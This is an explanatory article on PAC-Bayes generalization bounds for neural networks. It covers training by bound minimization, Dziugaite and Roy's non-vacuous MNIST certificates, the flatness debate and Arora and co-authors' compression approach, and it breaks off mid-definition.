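# Training neural networks on PAC-Bayes bounds: tight certificates and what they explain

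## What a PAC-Bayes bound is and how it can be used for training

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will err on new data, which one can compute from the model's training data. The limit holds with a probability that the user picks beforehand, such as 95 percent. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to a probability distribution over candidate models, which resembles the prior in Bayesian statistics. The theory dates from the late 1990s, when *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) offered such bounds as an alternative to the capacity measures that learning theory then relied on.

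Since 2017, researchers have trained large neural networks by directly minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, which produces both a model and a certificate of its error. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), most of the strongest computable certificates for deep networks have come from PAC-Bayes and the related idea of model compression. The two main questions are whether such training can give accurate models with certificates close to their true error, and whether a bound optimized to be tight still helps explain why neural networks generalize, meaning why they do about as well on new data as on their training data.

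### Risk, empirical risk and the failure of counting

Suppose that examples, say images with labels, come independently from some unknown distribution. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk r(h) is the share of the n examples in the sample that h mislabels. For a classifier that someone picked before seeing the sample, r(h) is a fair estimate of R(h), and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

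R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 3.9 percentage points.

Training breaks this argument. As Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, explains, a learned parameter depends on the sample, so its empirical risk is no longer a sum of independent errors and its expected value is no longer the risk. Out of many candidates, the one with the fewest errors on the sample is partly good and partly lucky. The usual repair is to require the inequality to hold for all candidates at once. If there are M of them, each gets a failure probability of δ/M, and the chance that any of the M inequalities fails is then at most δ. This gives the finite-class bound, valid for every h in the class:

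R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the margin depends on the number of classifiers M only through ln M, it stays small for small classes. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the margin is 6.2 points, so an empirical risk of 26 percent comes with a guarantee of 32.2 percent. Its next example is a toy neural network with 100 hidden units, input images of 100 by 100 pixels, and weights that can only be +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks, so ln M is about 693,000. With 10,000 training images the margin is 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.9). Even with no training errors, the bound on the error rate would be 590 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. A million images would lower the bound to 59 percent,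 still worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

A bound of 100 percent or more is vacuous because it rules nothing out. Real networks have continuous weights, so M is infinite, and classical theory replaces ln M with measures of how flexibly the class can fit labels, such as the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. These also give vacuous bounds once a network has many more weights than examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that such networks can fit even random labels. If binary labels are set by coin tosses, some network in the class fits the sample perfectly and still errs half the time on new data. A margin that depends only on the class and the sample size has to cover this network too, so it must be at least 50 points, even when the labels are real and the trained network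 is excellent. The solution is to let the margin depend on the particular model that training finds.

### From counting to a prior and a posterior

The finite-class bound splits the failure probability δ equally among the candidates, and nothing requires an equal split. Let P be any probability distribution over the candidates, chosen without looking at the sample, and give each h the share δP(h). The shares still add up to δ, and the same argument yields

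R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) starts from this inequality, which does not depend on the size of the class. A candidate with high prior probability therefore gets a small margin even if the class is infinite. Lotfi and colleagues interpret the new term as a description length, because an optimal code for P uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits to encode h. On this reading, the bound favours models with short descriptions.

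P is the prior. It can express a belief about which models will do well, but it need not. The inequality holds even if P matches the data poorly, although the bound will then be loose.

For a network with continuous weights this version is still useless, because any single setting of the weights has prior probability zero and the penalty is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory therefore drops the single model and works with a distribution Q over weights, the posterior. The classifier becomes a randomized one, which draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. Write R(Q) and r(Q) for the risk and the empirical risk averaged over Q. The penalty is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence from posterior to prior,

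KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

in units called nats. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. McAllester's bound then reads: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one h in a countable class, the KL term equals ln(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the earlier one, up to small terms. If the prior is uniform over M candidates and Q is uniform over K of them, the KL term is ln(M/K). So when a sizeable fraction of the candidates fits the data about equally well, the penalty is small no matter how large M is. Lotfi and colleagues describe this saving as getting "bits back", because someone who does not care which good model comes out does not need to describe one in full.

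With networks the usual choice is Gaussian. Take d weights, a prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ for each weight, and a posterior centred on m with standard deviation s. Then

KL = ‖m‖²/2σ² + (d/2)·( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

The left part grows with the distance that training has moved the centre, and the right part grows with how precisely training has set the weights. Setting every weight ten times more precisely than the prior did, s = σ/10, adds about 1.8 nats per weight. For a million weights that is 1.8 million nats, which is too large for the bound to be useful with any ordinary data set. The network therefore needs to tolerate a lot of noise in most of its weights without its error rate rising.

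### Why the bound can serve as a training objective

McAllester's square root is awkward to minimize. A simpler form goes back to work that Catoni published in 2004. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, write it with a positive number λ, the temperature (Alquier uses its inverse):

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

The sample is random, so the empirical risks and any posterior the trainer derives from them are random too. The prior, the temperature, the confidence level, the loss and the set of candidate networks must all be fixed before the sample is drawn. The inequality then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors simultaneously, including one the trainer chooses after seeing the data.

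The proof is short enough to show where this comes from.

1. For one fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality in exponential form states that the average of exp((R(h) − r(h))/λ) over possible samples is at most exp(1/(8nλ²)).
2. The same limit holds after a further averaging over h drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, one may swap the order and average over h inside, over samples outside.
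3. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan turns an average under the prior into a maximum over posteriors: for any bounded function g, the logarithm of the P-average of exp(g) equals the largest value, over all Q, of the Q-average of g minus KL(Q‖P). With g = (R − r)/λ, the inner average becomes the exponential of the worst case over every possible Q.
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives the bound.

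The probability statement in the last step concerns a single event, in which the bound holds for every posterior at once, including the worst one for the sample at hand. The trainer can therefore search freely, and the bound holds even if the search doesn't find the best posterior. McAllester makes the same point about the simpler bound with prior weights, where the guarantee holds even if the search over the candidates is incomplete. The method would be useless for neural networks without this property, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best posterior.

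Tuning the temperature λ on the sample voids the guarantee unless the trainer restricts λ to a finite grid and adds λ times the logarithm of the grid's size to the bound. A prior learned from data also requires a correction to the bound, unless the trainer learns it from a separate portion of the data.

For a fixed temperature the best posterior has an explicit formula. Only r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) depends on Q. Define the Gibbs posterior

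G(h) = P(h)·exp(−r(h)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the P-average of exp(−r(h)/λ), so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) = λ·KL(Q‖G) − λ·ln Z.

The last term does not involve Q, and the divergence from Q to G reaches its minimum of zero when Q = G. The minimizer is therefore G, the prior with each candidate reweighted by the exponential of minus its empirical risk over the temperature. At a high temperature it barely differs from the prior, but as the temperature falls it concentrates on the candidates with the fewest training errors. Catoni takes the name and the analogy from statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs measure describes a system of particles at a given temperature. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule with the risk in place of the negative log-likelihood, but its justification is different because such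 distributions come from optimizing a generalization bound (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). McAllester showed that for finite classes a Gibbs distribution also minimizes the square-root bound.

Nobody can compute Z for a network with a million weights, so in practice one restricts Q to Gaussians and adjusts their means and variances by gradient descent on the bound. The error rate is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, do this and then compute a separate certificate for the error rate after training. They call their goal self-certified learning, which means using all the data both to learn the predictor and to certify it.

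The algebraic form of the bound also affects the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train on several variants that are tighter when errors are rare. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compared forms of the bound used to certify language models that act as judges. A generalized version of Catoni's bound was the tightest, and McAllester's form was looser by about 0.015 on average, on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

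### An example with two predictors

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, with two predictors and a sample of 500 data points. One predictor makes no mistakes on the sample and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each predictor probability one half, the temperature is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.

The Gibbs posterior multiplies the coin-flipper's weight by exp(−0.5/0.01) = exp(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²², so almost all its weight falls on the perfect predictor. The posterior's empirical risk is therefore essentially zero. The KL term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds 0.007 when multiplied by the temperature. The confidence term 0.01 × ln 20 adds 0.030, and 1/(8 × 500 × 0.01) adds 0.025. The total is 0.062, so with 95 percent confidence the randomized classifier errs on at most 6.2 percent of new examples.

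Very little of this comes from the penalty for learning. Most of it is the ordinary uncertainty of a sample of 500, which would be present even with a single predictor. The authors illustrate this with a second prior, which puts all its mass on one predictor with an empirical risk of 10 percent. No learning takes place, so the KL term is zero, and the bound is 0.155. This prior has a lower average error than the uniform one, 10 percent against 25, but a much worse certificate. The uniform prior has the better certificate because it puts a lot of probability on the perfect predictor. If it had given that predictor a probability of only one in a million, the KL term would have been 13.8 nats and the bound 0.193 at the same temperature.

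### The held-out bound

A held-out bound is a simple alternative to a PAC-Bayes certificate. To compute it, one sets aside some examples, trains the model on the rest, and counts its errors on the held-out examples. Because the trained model does not depend on those examples, the count follows a binomial distribution. An exact upper limit on the risk is then the largest error rate at which that many errors or fewer would have probability at least δ. This bound needs no prior, posterior or KL term, and it works for any model. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, its margin shrinks like 1/n when errors are close to zero and like 1/√n in general, where n is the number of held-out examples.

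A held-out test does very well on the two-predictor problem. With 250 examples used for training and 250 held out, the perfect predictor makes no held-out errors, which gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent on its error rate. Catoni's bound gives 6.2 percent and McAllester's gives 10.9. Much of that gap arises because these two formulas are loose when errors are rare. The sharper "kl" form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives about 1.5 percent on the same 500 examples, which is still slightly above the held-out limit.

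A held-out bound requires setting aside data that could have been used for training. Practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 percent of their examples for testing, according to figures cited by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, and a model trained on less data may be worse. This hardly matters with a huge data set, but it might with a few hundred medical images, where the case for a certificate that needs no test set is strongest. Long before anyone had a useful bound for a deep network, Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, therefore recommended reporting results with the test set bound and using bounds computed on the training set to motivate learning algorithms. The blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* summarizes the algorithm as "minimize the bound".

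### Certifying, training and explaining

Langford's advice already distinguishes two uses of a bound, and a third use has caused most of the debate. For certification, a bound only has to be valid and close to the true risk, and the held-out bound is the standard to beat.

A bound is useful for training if lowering it leads to better models, even if the bound is loose. The training objective need not even remain a valid bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe an earlier, Bayesian-inspired method that multiplies the KL term by a tunable factor. This method provides no certificate, but it still produced networks with competitive test errors.

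Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recall that classical generalization theory aimed both to give tight guarantees and to explain generalization. They also report a concern, dating back to 2018, that optimizing a bound may make it numerically tighter but less insightful. The held-out bound is often the tightest certificate available, yet it does not explain generalization at all, since it would be the same for a neural network, a decision tree or a lucky guesser with the same number of held-out errors.

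What counts as an explanation is debatable. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a predictive theory, including rigour and ease of computation, which also matter for certificates. For explanation in particular, three questions seem to matter most.

One question about a PAC-Bayes bound is whether it contains an identifiable property of the network or the data that could account for low error. The KL term only measures distance from the prior, so its meaning depends on what the prior favours. If the prior favours short descriptions, a small KL term means that the trained network is compressible, which is a possible reason for it to generalize. A small KL term means only that further training changed little if the prior is centred on a network already trained to high accuracy. Picard-Weibel and colleagues write that, with this kind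 of prior, PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight".

A bound can also be judged by whether it changes with the true error when conditions change. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a prediction that rises when the data get harder, for instance from handwritten digits to photographs or from true labels to corrupted ones, that falls with more training examples, and that tracks differences between architectures and between optimizers. This is separate from tightness, since a bound that was always ten times the true error would be a poor certificate but a rather good explanation. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats the dependence on sample size as a fundamental requirement, however large the bound's value, and reports that some bounds for deep networks grow with more data when training uses small batches. No bound known at the time met all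 of its criteria.

A PAC-Bayes bound may not cover all of learning, from the untrained weights to the network that people actually use. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) requires a theory to apply to the network that gradient descent learns, without modification or explicit regularization. A PAC-Bayes bound may instead apply to a noisy or compressed version of that network, which leaves the original's performance unexplained. It may also leave out the early part of learning. As Lotfi and colleagues stress, the KL term constrains only the step from prior to posterior, so if the prior has already learned most of the task from other data, the bound does not explain that earlier learning.

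## The first non-vacuous bound for a large network: Dziugaite and Roy, 2017

A PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian posterior can be small only if a network tolerates a lot of noise in most of its weights. Langford and Caruana measured that tolerance in 2001, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They trained a small network in the usual way, then searched, for each weight separately, for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by either 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding noise to every weight at once lowers accuracy more, so they scaled all the noise levels down by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy was again 1 or 5 points. The resulting posterior was centred on the trained weights, wide for weights that had little effect on accuracy and narrow for the others. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight.

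The networks had two hidden units. One training set had 100 examples from a synthetic problem, and the other had 200 from the standard ADULT benchmark. With so little data, the best bound for an ordinary network of this kind was vacuous by a wide margin. The bound for the randomized classifier was two to three orders of magnitude lower, and non-vacuous. It also followed the true error a little during training, but it was a weak guide to when training should stop. On both problems the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of a training example, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT.

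The weight-by-weight search does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has almost no effect on the training error. Testing each weight alone therefore gives little information about which groups of weights matter together. They instead adjusted all the noise levels jointly by gradient descent on the bound itself. Hinton and van Camp had minimized a similar sum of training error and KL divergence in 1993, for networks with four hidden units, but they did not compute an error bound.

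### The flat-minima hypothesis

Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why networks trained on real labels with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) do well on new data. SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Its success was puzzling because experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had just shown that SGD can also fit large networks to random labels almost perfectly.

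One possible answer dates from the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima of the training loss should generalize better because they have short descriptions. At a flat minimum, small changes in the weights barely raise the loss, so a few digits are enough to specify each weight. At a sharp minimum, the same changes raise the loss a lot, so the weights have to be written down to many digits.

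Dziugaite and Roy hypothesized that SGD finds a good solution only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds it. A PAC-Bayes bound can quantify this. If the volume is large, a broad posterior can fit inside it and still make few training errors, and a broad posterior has a small KL term if it is also not far from the prior.

### From a trained network to a certificate

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Grouping the digits this way made the task a two-class problem, the kind that standard PAC-Bayes bounds cover. The networks were fully connected, with two to four layers, and trained on 55,000 images for 20 passes through the data. Dziugaite and Roy also recorded the random initial weights w₀.

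Dziugaite and Roy placed a Gaussian posterior Q around each trained network. Q adds independent noise to each weight, with a separate standard deviation sᵢ for each. Its centre m starts at the SGD solution, but the optimization may move it.

The prior P is a Gaussian with the same variance σ² for every weight, centred at the initial weights w₀ instead of zero. This is allowed because the initial weights are random and do not depend on the data. In the Gaussian formula for the KL term, ‖m − w₀‖ therefore replaces ‖m‖, and each weight contributes its own noise level sᵢ.

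Dziugaite and Roy justify centring the prior on the random initialization w₀ by the symmetries of neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the classifier, so every network has a huge number of equivalent versions. A prior centred on zero gives them all the same density, whereas training tends to end near a version close to w₀.

Centring the prior on the initial weights w₀ instead of zero makes the KL term much smaller. For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, at the prior variance where the optimization started, e⁻⁶, it removes the roughly 120,000 nats that the initial weights alone would otherwise add. Swaps of hidden units can account for only a small part of this reduction, because by a lemma in the paper, averaging over all orderings of the 600 units would reduce the KL term by at most ln(600!), or about 3,200 nats.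 The rest is presumably because training moves most weights only a little from where they started.

No single σ² suits every network, and picking one after training would make the prior depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy therefore allowed only the values σ² = 0.1·exp(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th value a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). As in the finite-class bound, these probabilities add up to δ, so the trainer may use whichever value gives the best bound. At σ² = e⁻⁶, allowing this choice adds about 12 nats, which is negligible next to a KL term in the thousands.

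The underlying bound is the sharper "kl" form. Write

kl(r‖p) = r·ln(r/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

for the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probability r and p. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q and every allowed σ²,

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ B,

B = ( KL(Q‖P) + 2·ln(100·ln(0.1/σ²)) + ln(π²n/6δ) ) / (n − 1).

Gradient descent can't minimize the resulting limit on R(Q) directly, because the error rate has no useful gradient and a limit close to 100 percent barely changes with B. Dziugaite and Roy made two replacements. They used the inequality 2(r − p)² ≤ kl(r‖p) to replace the bound with a looser one that has a useful slope, R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(B/2). They also replaced the error rate with the logistic loss, a smooth function scaled so that it is never below the error count. At each of 200,000 steps, the algorithm draws one random perturbation of the weights, computes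 the loss of the perturbed network on the training images, and adjusts m, the sᵢ and σ² together.

The final certificate uses the error rate and the kl form again. Dziugaite and Roy rounded σ² to an allowed value, drew 150,000 networks from the posterior, and used their training errors to compute an upper limit on r(Q), which is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the estimate. They then solved numerically for the largest p that satisfies kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ B. For the network with 600 hidden units, r(Q) is 2.8 percent and the KL term is 5,144 nats, so B is about 0.094 and p is 16.1 percent. The looser square-root form would have given 24.5 percent. The failure probabilities are δ = 0.025 for the bound and 0.01 for the sampling, so the certificate holds with probability 96.5 percent.

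### Certificates of 16 to 22 percent

| Hidden layers × units | Weights | SGD network, test error | Randomized classifier, training error | Randomized classifier, test error | Certificate | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 5,144 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 5,977 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 5,791 |
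| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 6,534 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 8,558 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 7,861 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous | 201,131 |

As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. The largest network had about 43 weights per training image. Bounds based on the VC dimension would have been vacuous, since the best known upper limits on that dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million for these networks.

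The PAC-Bayes bounds are poor certificates. They were roughly five to six times as high as held-out bounds on the same classifiers, which came to about 3 percent (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained much tighter certificates). They also cover only the randomized classifier, whose test error is about twice that of the network SGD found, 3.4 percent against 1.8 for the smallest one-layer network and 3.2 against 1.3 for the deepest.

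Dziugaite and Roy stress how little the certificate grows, from 17.0 percent for the smallest network to 22.3 percent for the largest, while the number of weights grows sevenfold. The test error, however, does not grow with network size. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error in the table and the second-highest certificate. The differences in test error are small and, with one run per architecture, could be partly noise, but these results show no sign that networks with lower certificates have lower test error.

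It separates real from random labels much more clearly. SGD fitted the random labels almost perfectly too, with a training error of 0.7 percent after 120 passes. When Dziugaite and Roy then optimized the bound, the KL term was 39 times as large as with real labels on the same architecture, the training error rose to 11.2 percent, and the penalty √(B/2) alone was 135 percent.

The optimizer is partly responsible for this failure. The best response to random labels is to leave the posterior equal to the prior, which gives a KL term of zero and an empirical risk of about 50 percent. The same formula would then have given a certificate of about 52 percent, which is non-vacuous and correct. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the error should ideally have risen to nearly 50 percent. The 135 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how much information the network had stored about the labels and how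 hard it was for gradient descent to discard it.

### What a witness to generalization explains

Dziugaite and Roy argued that an explanation of generalization needs non-vacuous bounds. Suppose SGD tends to find networks with small weights, and some theorem links small weights to low error. If the theorem's bound on the actual network's error is above 100 percent, the network could misclassify every example without contradicting the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the network's small weights lead to low error.

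Many theorists accepted that bounds based on the size of the weights explained generalization at least qualitatively. Dziugaite and Roy computed one of the best such bounds, which uses a quantity called the path norm, for a network with 600 hidden units on the same task. They favored the bound by starting from much smaller weights than usual and by tuning one of its constants without accounting for that tuning in the bound. It still became vacuous within the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. Penalizing the path norm kept the bound under 100 percent only when the penalty was strong enough to leave a training error of 20 or 30 percent, and even then the guarantee was no better than guessing.

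By this argument, a complete proof that a network generalizes requires a non-vacuous bound. The argument does not show that such a bound is enough to explain why the network generalizes, and Arora and co-authors objected in 2018 that a bound made small by numerical optimization gives little insight into the cause. Dziugaite and Roy themselves wrote that "we cannot entirely explain the magnitude of generalization", and described the optimized posterior as a "witness to generalization". In mathematics, a witness is an object whose existence proves a claim. The optimized posterior proves that a broad region of good networks exists near the SGD solution, at least on binary MNIST.

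The result does not show why SGD ends up in such a region. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD must find one under natural conditions, though they suspected that one such condition might be that some classifier makes almost no errors on the task. They also left open how to get from the randomized classifier back to an ordinary network. Dziugaite's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), puts the claim a little more strongly, describing the method as "formalizing the notion of flat minima".

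### How much of the bound comes from flatness

The KL term can be small because the network tolerates a lot of noise or because its weights ended up close to their initial values. Only noise tolerance is related to flatness. Dziugaite and Roy's procedure mixes the two, and it also lets the centre of the posterior move away from the SGD solution, which they report was necessary to get bounds as tight as theirs.

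Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, objects that moving the centre means measuring the flatness of a different minimum. Dziugaite and Roy had checked for this by drawing 10,000 networks from the optimized posterior. None was closer to the posterior's centre than the SGD solution, measured in the posterior's standard deviations, so they concluded that the SGD solution was well inside the region.

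That test is lenient, however, because in 471,000 dimensions almost every random draw lies about 686 standard deviations from the centre. The SGD solution would have passed even if every one of its weights had been 0.9 standard deviations from its central value. Passing shows that the SGD solution is not an outlier in the region, but a region centred on that solution might still be smaller or contain networks that make more errors.

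To separate the effects of the ingredients, Pitas kept the centre of the posterior fixed at the trained weights. Pitas trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, using each dataset with its original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. Pitas compared a prior centred on zero with one centred on the random initialization, using the same noise level for every weight. With the second prior, Pitas also tried a posterior with a separately optimized noise level for each weight, as in the 2017 paper. Statisticians call this the mean-field approximation because it ignores correlations between weights.

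On MNIST, moving the centre of the prior from zero to the initialization made vacuous bounds non-vacuous. Optimizing the individual noise levels then improved them negligibly or not at all. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous, whatever the prior and posterior.

This weakens the flatness reading but doesn't refute it. When the prior and the posterior have the same variance σ² for every weight, the KL term reduces to

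KL(Q‖P) = ‖m − w₀‖²/2σ².

Flatness still matters in this formula, since a network that tolerates twice the noise has a quarter of the penalty. But one noise level for the whole network gives about as good a bound as hundreds of thousands of tuned ones. The bound therefore depends on the overall tolerance to noise and the distance from the initial weights, but hardly on the detailed shape of the region Dziugaite and Roy set out to map. Distance from initialization seems at least as good a candidate for the cause as flatness.

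The "negligible" result partly reflects an optimizer that stopped short of the best solution. When Pitas approximated the loss near the minimum by a quadratic and solved for the best noise levels exactly, the MNIST bounds improved by 5 to 10 percent over those from gradient descent. Choosing the prior's variances in the same way gained another 5 to 10 percent, though this breaks the rule that the prior can't depend on the data. Even these bounds were far from tight.

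Allowing correlated noise among the weights that feed the same unit improved the MNIST bounds by a further 4 to 8 percent at medium to low training error. In *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019) repeated the 2017 procedure on MNIST with all ten classes and also found that capturing correlations between weights tightens the bound. So the shape of the region carries some information that independent noise misses. None of these experiments isolates what Dziugaite and Roy gained by moving the centre.

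### Flatness as a cause of generalization

Even if a bound's value is due to flatness, flatness may not be why networks generalize in practice. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in 2017 that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the classifier. In the first version of their paper, Dziugaite and Roy replied that flatness can be sufficient for generalization without being necessary. The reply is correct, and it applies well to a PAC-Bayes bound. Rescaling the layers can make a network's bound useless, but the bound for the weights that SGD found remains valid.

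Recent experiments support this weaker claim better than a general preference for flat minima. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without common aids to generalization, such as weight decay and data augmentation. They used sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by the rescaling trick. The networks trained with these aids often ended in sharper minima but still had lower test errors. This happened even with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat minima. Among the networks trained without any of these aids, flatter minima went with a smaller gap between training and test performance.

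Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained networks on 60 to 60,000 MNIST images and measured how far they could push the weights in random directions before the loss on the 60-image set exceeded a threshold. The network trained on only those 60 images had a much larger low-loss region than the one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the other. Within a single data set, flatter minima still tended to generalize better.

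This does not contradict the PAC-Bayes bound, which divides the KL term by the number of examples. In Fan and colleagues' main MNIST experiment, a thousandfold increase in data reduced the largest tolerable perturbation by a factor of only about 3.6. If the posterior's noise shrinks at a similar rate, and the distance from the initial weights does not grow too much, the KL term per example still falls steeply. The improvement would then come from the additional data. Flatness could not explain it, because the minimum becomes less flat as the data increases.

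The same experiments partly explain why SGD finds flat regions at all, a question Dziugaite and Roy left open. A minimum twice as wide in each of N directions fills 2ᴺ times the volume, so almost any search is more likely to land in it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that the minimum reached by training on a given data set had a larger volume than minima from bigger data sets, when all were measured on the same examples. With few exceptions, networks that had also learned some wrong labels occupied smaller regions still. On two small artificial problems, the pattern no longer held once there was enough data, and training reached minima that were not the largest available.

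## A bound designed for insight: Arora and co-authors, 2018

Arora, Ge and colleagues responded to Dziugaite and Roy's paper within a year. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), they called it "very creative" but objected that it "provides little insight into favorable properties of networks". Picard-Weibel and colleagues were still making much the same complaint in 2025.

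The objection depends on what one thinks the theory is for. Anyone who wants to know whether a network generalizes can count its errors on held-out data. Dziugaite and Roy's certificates were several times looser than the estimate from such a test, so a bound of this kind has to be useful in some other way. Arora and colleagues hope that theory will identify "simple, measurable and intuitive properties" of well-trained networks, which could lead to better architectures and faster training.

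An optimized posterior doesn't help much with this. An engineer who looked at its hundreds of thousands of adjusted weights and noise levels would not learn what to change in the next network. Dziugaite and Roy had flatness in mind, but their certificate mixes it with distance from the initial weights. The premise is weaker when data are too scarce to hold any out. That scarcity is a reason to want certificates, but it doesn't make an optimized posterior more informative.

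### Replacing a network with a smaller one

Arora and colleagues go back to the finite-class bound. Take a trained network f that makes few errors on n training examples. Suppose that another classifier g gives nearly the same outputs on those examples but has only q adjustable parameters, each with at most b possible values. There are at most b to the power q such classifiers, so ln M is q·ln b, and the finite-class bound applies to g no matter how many weights f has. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, with high probability over the sample, some such g satisfies

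R(g) ≤ r_γ(f) + O( √( q·ln b / n ) ).

Here r_γ(f) is the share of training examples on which f's score for the correct label fails to beat every other score by more than a margin γ. Counting these narrow wins as errors leaves room for g's scores to differ slightly from f's. (The paper lets each score differ by up to γ, but two scores could then close a gap of 2γ, so the argument really needs γ/2.)

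The compression can also use any information fixed before seeing the data, which Arora and colleagues call a helper string. If the helper string is the network's random initial weights, g only has to encode how training changed them. This improved Arora and colleagues' bounds, just as centring the prior on the initial weights improved Dziugaite and Roy's.

The theorem only requires g to exist, so nobody has to compute it or use it in practice. The argument still lacks a measurable property of f that guarantees a small g.

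### Noise stability

Compressing a layer introduces an error into its output, which later layers may amplify. Earlier bounds assumed that every later layer amplifies the error by the largest factor it can apply to any input. The product of these factors over many layers is enormous.

Arora and colleagues found that when noise is added to the input of one layer in real networks, the resulting relative error shrinks rapidly in the layers above. They trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92.45 percent accuracy on validation images. They then added Gaussian noise with a norm equal to 10 percent of the input's norm and measured the relative error at each higher layer.

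A single layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, is enough to show how this can happen. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, but real inputs may lie in the few directions that A amplifies most. Suppose the input has 100 dimensions and the noise is 10 percent as large as the input. If A leaves everything unchanged, the noise is still 10 percent at the output. If A keeps only the direction in which the input lies, it removes the noise in the other 99 dimensions, and the remaining noise is about 1 percent as large as the input.

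The layer cushion measures this effect. For a layer with weight matrix A, it is the smallest value, over the training examples, of

‖Ax‖ / ( ‖A‖_F·‖x‖ ),

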